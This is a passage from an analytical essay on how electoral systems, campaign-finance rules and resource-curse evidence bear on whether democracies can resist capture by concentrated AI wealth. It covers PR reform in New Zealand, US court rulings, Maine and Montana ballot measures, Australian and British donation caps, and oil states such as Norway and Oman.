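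Polls before the referendum in Ontario, Canada, found that much of the public had heard little about the proposed electoral system, even though a citizens' assembly had written the proposal. Voters who don't understand a new system have good reason to keep the old one, so opponents need only raise doubts. A wealthy industry that benefited from the existing system could pay for such a campaign, though in most of these votes the established parties provided plenty of opposition themselves.

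### Why winners keep the system, and why New Zealand changed it

A governing party that introduces proportional representation (PR) usually gives up seats. In 2024 the British Labour Party won 411 of 650 seats with about a third of the vote. Exact PR would have given it roughly 220, so Labour MPs who backed the change would have been voting to eliminate about 190 of their party's seats. Losing parties have a reason to want reform but lack the votes to pass it, and they lose that reason if they later win under the old rules.

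Canada's Liberals followed this pattern. In 2015, Justin Trudeau promised that year's election would be the last under plurality voting. His party then won 54% of the seats with 39% of the vote, and he dropped the promise in 2017, saying the country had not agreed on a replacement.

In New Zealand, unusual election results had discredited the old system. The Labour Party won more votes but fewer seats than National in both 1978 and 1981, and in 1981 a third party won 21% of the vote and two of the 92 seats. A Labour government then appointed a royal commission, an independent inquiry, which recommended mixed-member PR in 1986. Most leading politicians in both parties disliked the idea.

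New Zealand's two main parties lost control of electoral reform by competing with each other. Labour's leader, David Lange, promised a referendum during the 1987 campaign, but Labour won and did not hold one. National attacked Labour for breaking its word, made the same promise in 1990 and won. By then both parties had pushed through market reforms that many of their own voters opposed, and voters wanted to restrain whichever party governed. In a non-binding referendum in 1992, 85% voted to change the electoral system, and a binding referendum followed a year later.

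Peter Shirtcliffe, who chaired the country's largest telecommunications company, led a well-funded campaign against the new system. The campaign may have narrowed the result, but it also let supporters present PR as something big business feared. In 2011 a National government put the system to another vote, and 58% of voters chose to keep it.

New Zealand shows that voters can impose proportional representation on reluctant parties, and that it can last once the parties have adapted. But this took an independent commission, two broken or unwanted promises and widespread anger at both main parties. Reformers elsewhere can ask for a commission, but they cannot arrange the promises or the anger.

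### How American courts came to protect political spending

The legal obstacle to limiting money in American elections dates from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). The Supreme Court reasoned that reaching an audience costs money, so a limit on political spending also limits speech. It struck down limits on what candidates and independent groups could spend, but upheld limits on gifts to candidates because a large gift can be made in return for political favors. The Court refused to let governments restrict some people's speech to make others' relatively louder, an idea it called "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". American legislators can therefore defend a limit as a way to prevent corruption, but not as a way to give rich and poor more equal influence.

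Two 2010 rulings built on this reasoning and led to super PACs. In *Citizens United*, the Court held that spending without a candidate's cooperation does not corrupt the candidate, even when a corporation or union pays for it. In *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a lower court then reasoned that gifts to a group that only spends independently cannot corrupt either. The Supreme Court has never reviewed the second ruling.

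In *McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014), the Court struck down limits on the total a person could give to all federal candidates and parties combined. It also ruled that Congress may limit contributions only to prevent the exchange of money for official acts, not to curb the gratitude or access that donors gain. In Kalla and Broockman's experiment, congressional offices gave donors better access, but the Court's definition of corruption excludes such access, so it cannot justify a limit.

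On 30 June 2026 the Court also struck down limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates, in a case led by Republicans (Law360, *Supreme Court Axes Campaign Spending Caps*). The conservative justices were in the majority (Sherman 2026, *Supreme Court strikes down limits on party spending in federal elections*). The Court had upheld the same limits in 2001, reasoning that without them donors could use a party to get around the cap on gifts to candidates. In the 2026 cycle a person could give a national party committee $44,300 a year, far more than they could give a candidate, and the party can now plan unlimited advertising with its candidates.

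Bolster and von Spakovsky (2026), in *First Amendment wins at Supreme Court to the horror of liberal justices*, call it common sense to let parties spend as much as they like on their own candidates. The change could weaken single-issue donors if it moves money from super PACs to parties, which have to care about more than AI. But donors can still give super PACs any amount, so the very rich can now influence elections through parties as well as super PACs.

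Some protections remain legal. The Court has upheld disclosure rules, limits on direct gifts to candidates, and public funding that candidates can choose to accept. Washington State's supreme court unanimously upheld Seattle's democracy vouchers in 2019, and the city's voters renewed the programme's funding in 2025. Spending limits would require a more sympathetic Court or a constitutional amendment, which needs a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and approval by 38 states.

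### Maine's cap and Montana's ban

Reformers in Maine are challenging the reasoning of the *SpeechNow* ruling. In 2024 about 75% of the state's voters approved a cap of $5,000 a year on gifts to committees that spend independently on state elections. Two conservative committees sued, and a federal magistrate judge blocked the cap in July 2025. The federal appeals court in Boston heard arguments a year later (Miller, 2026, *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs*). No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

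The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, whose group Equal Citizens supports the cap, defends it in *If not now, when?* (2026). The cap's supporters distinguish giving money from spending it. They argue that even if an independent advertisement corrupts nobody, a politician can still promise a favour in return for a $1 million gift to a friendly super PAC. If the Supreme Court accepted this argument, other states and Congress could impose similar caps, which would stop donors from putting $25 million into a group like Leading the Future. Donors could still spend $25 million on their own advertising, which *Buckley* protects, but they would have to run it in their own names.

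Montana has tried to avoid the question of speech. On 3 November 2026 its voters approved Initiative 194 by 65% to 34%, barring corporations from spending money to influence elections. Donald Trump had won the state by nearly 20 points two years earlier, as Political Wire's *Montana Tests a Novel Way Around Citizens United* (2026) notes, so the idea appeals to conservatives too. The legal theory is that a corporation has only the powers that state law gives it, so a state may decline to grant the power to spend on politics. Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress, whose work inspired the initiative, argues that no Supreme Court ruling has required states to grant it.

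Opponents filed a federal lawsuit against the Montana Plan on election night, 18 minutes before the Associated Press called the result, according to The Free Speech Center's *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* (2026). The plaintiffs include the state Republican Party, which relies on corporate gifts for its independent spending. They argue that the law amounts to a ban on organisations' speech and is too vague for them to know what they may do. News corporations are exempt (Winger, *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative*, 2026).

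Precedent favours the plaintiffs. In 2012 the Supreme Court overturned an older Montana ban on corporate political spending without hearing oral argument. Courts also generally forbid states from making people give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, and incorporation is a benefit. Moore correctly replies that courts have never decided whether a state can withhold this particular power, but they may still reject the theory.

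Ambarian (2026) reports in *AG Knudsen won't defend Montana political spending in federal court* that the state's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, will not defend the law. The group behind the initiative has asked to defend it instead, according to O'Brien (2026), in *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban*. The law will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a judge intervenes. A similar law that Hawaii's legislature passed in May 2026 is also in court.

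If Montana's ban survives, neither Meta nor incorporated nonprofits that conceal their donors could pay for election campaigns there. Marc Andreessen and Elon Musk could still spend their own money. Maine's cap covers individuals as well as companies, so it would do more to limit AI founders.

Maine's voters separately approved a narrower restriction, a ban on political spending by companies in which a foreign government holds at least 5%. A federal judge has permanently blocked important parts of it, according to Erikson (2026), in *Free Speech For People’s Statement on the Federal District Court*. Voters keep approving such measures, and TriplePundit's *Montana, Michigan and More U.S. States Vote to Kick Big Money Out* (2026) reports that four states held votes on political money in November 2026. Judges are therefore a greater obstacle to these limits in the United States than public opinion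 is.

### Australia and Britain

In February 2025, Australia's parliament passed the kind of limits that American courts would strike down. The law caps gifts at A$50,000 a year from each donor to each recipient, and election spending at A$800,000 per candidate in a district and A$90 million per party nationally. The mining billionaire Clive Palmer put well over A$100 million into his own party's campaign in 2022, which the new caps would make illegal.

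Australian courts can strike down some such laws, because the High Court has found an implied freedom of political communication in the constitution. In 2019 it struck down a lower cap on election spending by outside groups in New South Wales. But in 2015 it had upheld the state's donation caps and accepted equal opportunity to take part in politics as a legitimate aim, which the US Supreme Court had rejected in 1976.

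Independent members of parliament complain that the 2025 law protects the two main parties, which wrote it together. Some independents who defeated sitting members in 2022 had each spent more than A$2 million, far above the new district cap of A$800,000. A large party can run general advertising in a close district without counting it towards that cap, as long as the advertising does not promote its candidate there. Because each state branch counts as a separate recipient, a donor can give a large party several times the A$50,000 limit. The law also raised public funding, but parties receive it in proportion to their past votes, so a newcomer has to campaign without it.

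Spending limits helped challengers in the British and Brazilian studies, so caps do not always protect incumbents. But those limits applied equally to rival candidates, whereas Australia's rules give established parties a way around the cap that independents lack. This would benefit a donor who had won over both main parties, because voters would find it harder to replace either. Parliament could fix the problem by counting all advertising aimed at a district towards the cap and funding new candidates before the election.

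British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament, and Britain bans paid political advertising on television and radio. But governments can also freely loosen the rules. In 2023 a Conservative government raised the national spending limit for parties by about 80%, to roughly £35 million. Britain has never had a general cap on donations. An official committee proposed one of £10,000 a year in 2011, but the main parties would not agree to it. The Conservatives relied on rich individuals for money, and Labour relied on trade unions.

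Labour's current reforms mainly target foreign money. In 2025 the government proposed requiring companies to earn enough in Britain or Ireland to cover their donations, and requiring parties to check where large gifts come from. Later that year, it emerged that Christopher Harborne, a British investor living in Thailand, had given £9 million to Reform UK, a right-wing party then leading the polls. In March 2026 the government said it would cap gifts from British citizens living abroad at £100,000 a year and suspend cryptocurrency donations.

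The company rule would not stop a large American AI developer with a profitable British subsidiary from donating. The cap on donors abroad would stop another gift like Harborne's, but Reform UK would lose far more money than Labour, so Reform's supporters can easily present the cap as an attack on a rival. A cap on every donor would be harder to dismiss as partisan and would do much more to limit the political influence of AI wealth, but Labour would also have to give up large donations.

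## Whether the protection would last as wealth concentrates further

The evidence on electoral systems, money rules and lotteries comes from times when governments needed their citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that advanced AI could end that need and leave governments behaving like those that depend on oil revenue. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) how humans could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without a coup or conspiracy. If they are right, a design that resists capture now could stop working later, even if nobody repealed it.

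### Why governments might stop needing their citizens

The argument starts from the claim that governments serve people largely because they depend on them. Drago and Laine think powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or rebelling. A government that wants more revenue has a reason to build schools and run honest courts, because productive citizens pay more tax. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this everyday dependence does more than elections to keep governments responsive. They cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers became more responsive as they came to need their subjects' taxes and military service.

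Votes would keep their legal force even if work lost its value. Retired people do little paid work, but parties still compete hard for their support. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less, because politicians would increasingly rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them. Automated surveillance could also let a government stop protests before they grew. Both are reasons to worry about who supplies officials with information and who controls the police, but neither shows that a government could safely ignore an election it might lose.

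The next premise is that AI will do most work more cheaply than people, so income will go to its owners instead of workers. Drago and Laine imagine companies that stop hiring junior staff and then automate management level by level. Past technology offers little support for this premise, since wages have made up about 60% of the US economy for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do harder ones, while AI may be able to do the harder ones too. Parents might still want human teachers. Although Drago and Laine reply that a government would have no economic reason to fund schools for children who would never earn taxable wages, parents' votes would still give it a political reason.

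AI wealth might also spread, either because people own shares in AI companies or because competition forces developers to cut prices and pass the gains on to users. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which models the United Kingdom, finds that competition would shrink the profits flowing to foreign AI owners but leave the government little to tax. Living on shares is also riskier than living on a wage, because a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while someone with only shares depends entirely on the state to protect those shares.

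Drago and Laine expect governments to get more of their revenue from AI companies and less from workers. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine suggest that rich countries will be in trouble when their budgets start to resemble those of Norway and Saudi Arabia.

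A government could tax AI wealth and spend the money on its citizens, but recent models suggest that existing taxes would do this badly. In the main scenario of *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), automation makes European economies 12% more productive, but deficits rise because income moves from heavily taxed labour to lightly taxed capital. The model holds tax policy constant, so it shows why governments would need new taxes, not that taxation must fail. In the British simulation, the ordinary corporate tax misses most AI profits because companies send them abroad as deductible licence fees. A levy on AI revenue earned in Britain would work better.

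*Position* (2026) proposes a "token tax" on AI and argues that governments must pass it before they lose the incentive to do so. But even if the tax succeeded, a state that got half its revenue from three AI companies would hesitate to regulate them, which is an extreme form of the dependence on business that Lindblom described.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, which would make them wealthier still. Rich owners disagree with one another, however, as the rival AI networks did in the 2026 elections. This helps the public on issues that divide the owners, such as safety rules, but not on those where they share an interest, such as low taxes on AI profits. The argument also holds if the owners don't cooperate, because each company or government may hand more decisions to AI for fear of falling behind a rival that does.

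Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that might stop them. People who expect to lose their jobs may organise long before they lose their political power. The local votes against data centres show that voters can react quickly to a visible change, although a gradual shift in who pays for the government would be much harder to see.

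### What oil did to democracy

No country yet depends on taxes from AI, so the closest evidence comes from countries rich in natural resources. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed hundreds of studies and found strong evidence that oil and gas make authoritarian governments last longer. Other minerals did not consistently have this effect. Between 1960 and 2008, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became a democracy.

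The usual explanation is that oil lets a ruler cut taxes and spend more on supporters, and people who pay little tax demand less in return. Ross describes an experiment by Laura Paler, with 1,863 Indonesian villagers, that supports part of this explanation. Villagers monitored officials more closely when the experiment concerned taxes, but not when it concerned a windfall.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo dispute the link in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argue that a lasting feature of a country, such as a weak state, could explain both its reliance on resources and its lack of democracy. To control for such differences, they followed countries over time, using data from as early as 1800, and found no resource curse.

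Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and concluded that both sides were partly right. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and at five times the rate of producers with at least $500 of oil income per person.

Andersen and Ross attribute the change to who received the money. Until the 1970s, a few international companies known as the Seven Sisters kept most of the profits from developing countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept new contracts. The timing fits, but democratisation also spread in the 1980s through Latin America and eastern Europe, where most countries had little oil.

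Oil's effect on existing democracies is less clear. Some studies find that it makes them more stable, while others find no effect or a benefit only for rich democracies with strong institutions. A democracy can survive and still serve its citizens less well. Ross cites seven studies within countries, including the United States, in which windfalls kept elected local officials in office longer. In Brazil, a 10% increase in windfall-like transfers raised the corruption found in random audits by 10 to 12 percentage points. The finding closest to capture by the rich comes from another study in the review, in which autocracies with more non-tax income spent more on social programmes, but democracies with more of it cut taxes on elites.

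### Why earlier institutions matter

Good institutions may decide whether resource wealth helps or harms a country. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006), in *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, model entrepreneurs who choose between producing goods and "grabbing", which means competing for a share of resource income through influence. Let λ be the amount of resource income a producer receives for each dollar a grabber receives. If λ is 0, grabbers take everything, and if it is 1, grabbing brings no advantage. Everyone chooses production if λ is at least

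λ* = R/(R + P),

where R is resource income and P is the total profit from production when nobody grabs.

Suppose R is $10 billion and P is $90 billion. The threshold is 0.1, so a country where λ is 0.3 is safe. If R grows tenfold and P stays the same, the threshold rises to 100/190, or about 0.53, and some entrepreneurs there will switch to grabbing. Institutions that make lobbying unprofitable today might therefore fail when there is much more to lobby for. AI would probably raise profits from ordinary production too, which would lower the threshold.

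Mehlum and colleagues tested the idea on economic growth between 1965 and 1990 in 42 countries whose resource exports exceeded 10% of GDP. In the half with worse institutions, each additional 10 percentage points of GDP in resource exports was associated with about 0.85 points less growth a year. In the better half, the reduction was 0.09 points, too small to distinguish from zero. But growth is only a distant proxy for freedom from capture, and the sorting of countries was imperfect. Venezuela was in the better half, though they also cite it as a country whose dysfunctional institutions encouraged grabbing.

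Masi and Ricciuti looked at democracy itself in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (2019). They compared 12 countries that experienced oil shocks with weighted combinations of similar countries that did not. Oil reduced democracy in the long run in most of the 12, but not in those that were already highly democratic. This suggests that reforms should come before the wealth does. Windfalls may also damage weak institutions further, which Mehlum and colleagues call a "double resource curse" in their companion article, *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?*

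Research on resource-rich countries does not settle whether proportional representation (PR) helps. *Avoiding the Resource Curse* finds that resources do more harm to growth under majoritarian systems than under PR, while *The Constitutional Channels of the Resource Curse* finds that they do more harm under PR. Both find that parliamentary democracies cope better than presidential ones, which suggests that the United States, with its presidential system, may be more vulnerable.

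### Norway and Oman

When Norway discovered oil in the 1960s, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and puts the state's oil income into a fund that invests abroad. By 2025 the fund was worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Under a budget guideline, governments normally take no more than about 3% of the fund a year. A government that wanted more would have to defend that in parliament and could lose the next election over it.

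The arrangement has held, and wealthy interests did not obviously take over Norway's economic policy, in which Mathisen and colleagues found no clear bias towards the rich. But Norwegians kept working, and about 70% of government revenue still comes from sources other than oil. Norway therefore shows that a strong democracy can manage a large windfall, but not what would happen if the state no longer needed its workers.

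Omanis could not vote their ruler out. Eibl and Hertog argue in *From Rents to Welfare* that threats from rebels in the 1960s and 1970s drove Oman's rulers to spend oil money on public welfare. Child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea had about the same resource income per person, but a small circle around its president controlled the money, and child deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

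Norwegians benefited because they could replace their government peacefully, and Omanis because their ruler feared a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that fear would protect people from a state equipped with advanced AI, which could detect most plots early and use cheap autonomous drones against an uprising. They also point out that a ruler who grants benefits under threat can withdraw them later. For these reasons, they think democracy is probably necessary to avoid the intelligence curse.

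### Where the comparison with oil fails

A tax like Norway's oil tax is much harder to impose on AI companies, unless several countries act together or tax sales where the customers live. An AI company can move its headquarters, patents and future data centres to another country, though not the data centres it has already built, whereas an oil company cannot move an oil field. Most countries will have no leading AI developer and will buy AI from abroad, so their position will be closer to an oil importer's than to Norway's.

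Ownership matters even more, because oil money strengthened rulers once governments controlled it, but private companies own the leading AI models. AI may be more like oil before the 1970s, when the Seven Sisters oil companies kept most of the profits through favourable contracts and by setting the prices at which their subsidiaries traded with one another. The licence fees in the British simulation would have a similar effect.

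Andersen and Ross found no sign that oil held back democracy in that period. This is somewhat reassuring, but they measured whether countries became democratic, not whether companies captured their oil policy. Ross also describes a study of five former Soviet states, which found that oil weakened state institutions only where the government dominated the industry. Private ownership may therefore make it harder for rulers to avoid accountability to their citizens, but it may also help companies influence those rulers.

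In other ways, AI could be worse than oil. Oil states still need people to serve as soldiers and officials, and AI might replace both. Oil also runs out, which gives governments a reason to develop other industries and educate the people who will work in them.

### If the largest fortunes grew tenfold

A simple example shows which money rules would keep working as fortunes grow. Suppose 100 large donors each have $1 billion and want to spend 0.1% of it, or $1 million, on an election. 100,000 ordinary donors give $50 each, for a total of $5 million. The large donors' wealth then grows tenfold, while everything else stays the same.

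The matching fund adds $8 to every dollar from an ordinary donor, as New York City's can, and does not limit large donors. The contribution limit is $3,500 per donor. In the last row, 5% of the money blocked by the limit still reaches the campaign, for example through an outside group.

| Rule | Large donors' share of the money now | Share after their wealth grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 95% | 99.5% |
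| Matching fund, no limit | 69% | 96% |
| Limit of $3,500 | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Limit of $3,500 with a 5% leak | 52% | 91% |

The matching fund multiplies ordinary donations by nine, so a tenfold rise in large donations more than cancels its effect. A donation limit with no loopholes keeps the balance between large and ordinary donations steady however rich the donors become. Even a small loophole upsets that balance, because the amount donors can get through it grows with their wealth. A limit that works tolerably well today could therefore fail later even if no new loophole opens.

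Public funding could keep up if it grew with the largest fortunes. In this example, the matching fund costs $40 million, which a 0.04% levy on the 100 large donors' wealth would cover. If their wealth grew tenfold, the same levy would raise $400 million. Using all of it to match ordinary donations would hold the large donors' share to 71%, barely higher than before. Combining the levy with a limit would keep their share much lower.

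The example assumes that large donors always give the same fraction of their wealth and that ordinary donors can still afford $50. If automation halved ordinary donations, the large donors' share under a limit with no loopholes would rise from 6.5% to 12%. Democracy vouchers would avoid this problem because the public pays for them. A donor's share of influence differs from their share of the money, because extra advertising brings diminishing returns.

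As wealth concentrates, the richest companies can offer officeholders larger rewards, though they gain no extra votes or places in a lottery. Guerrero's legislators would risk $300,000 in minimum salary by breaking the rules, which would deter fewer of them if a company could offer $10 million instead of $1 million. A fixed fine, such as the RAISE Act's $1 million maximum for a first violation, would also matter far less to a developer with ten times the revenue, whereas a fine set as a percentage of revenue would grow with the company.
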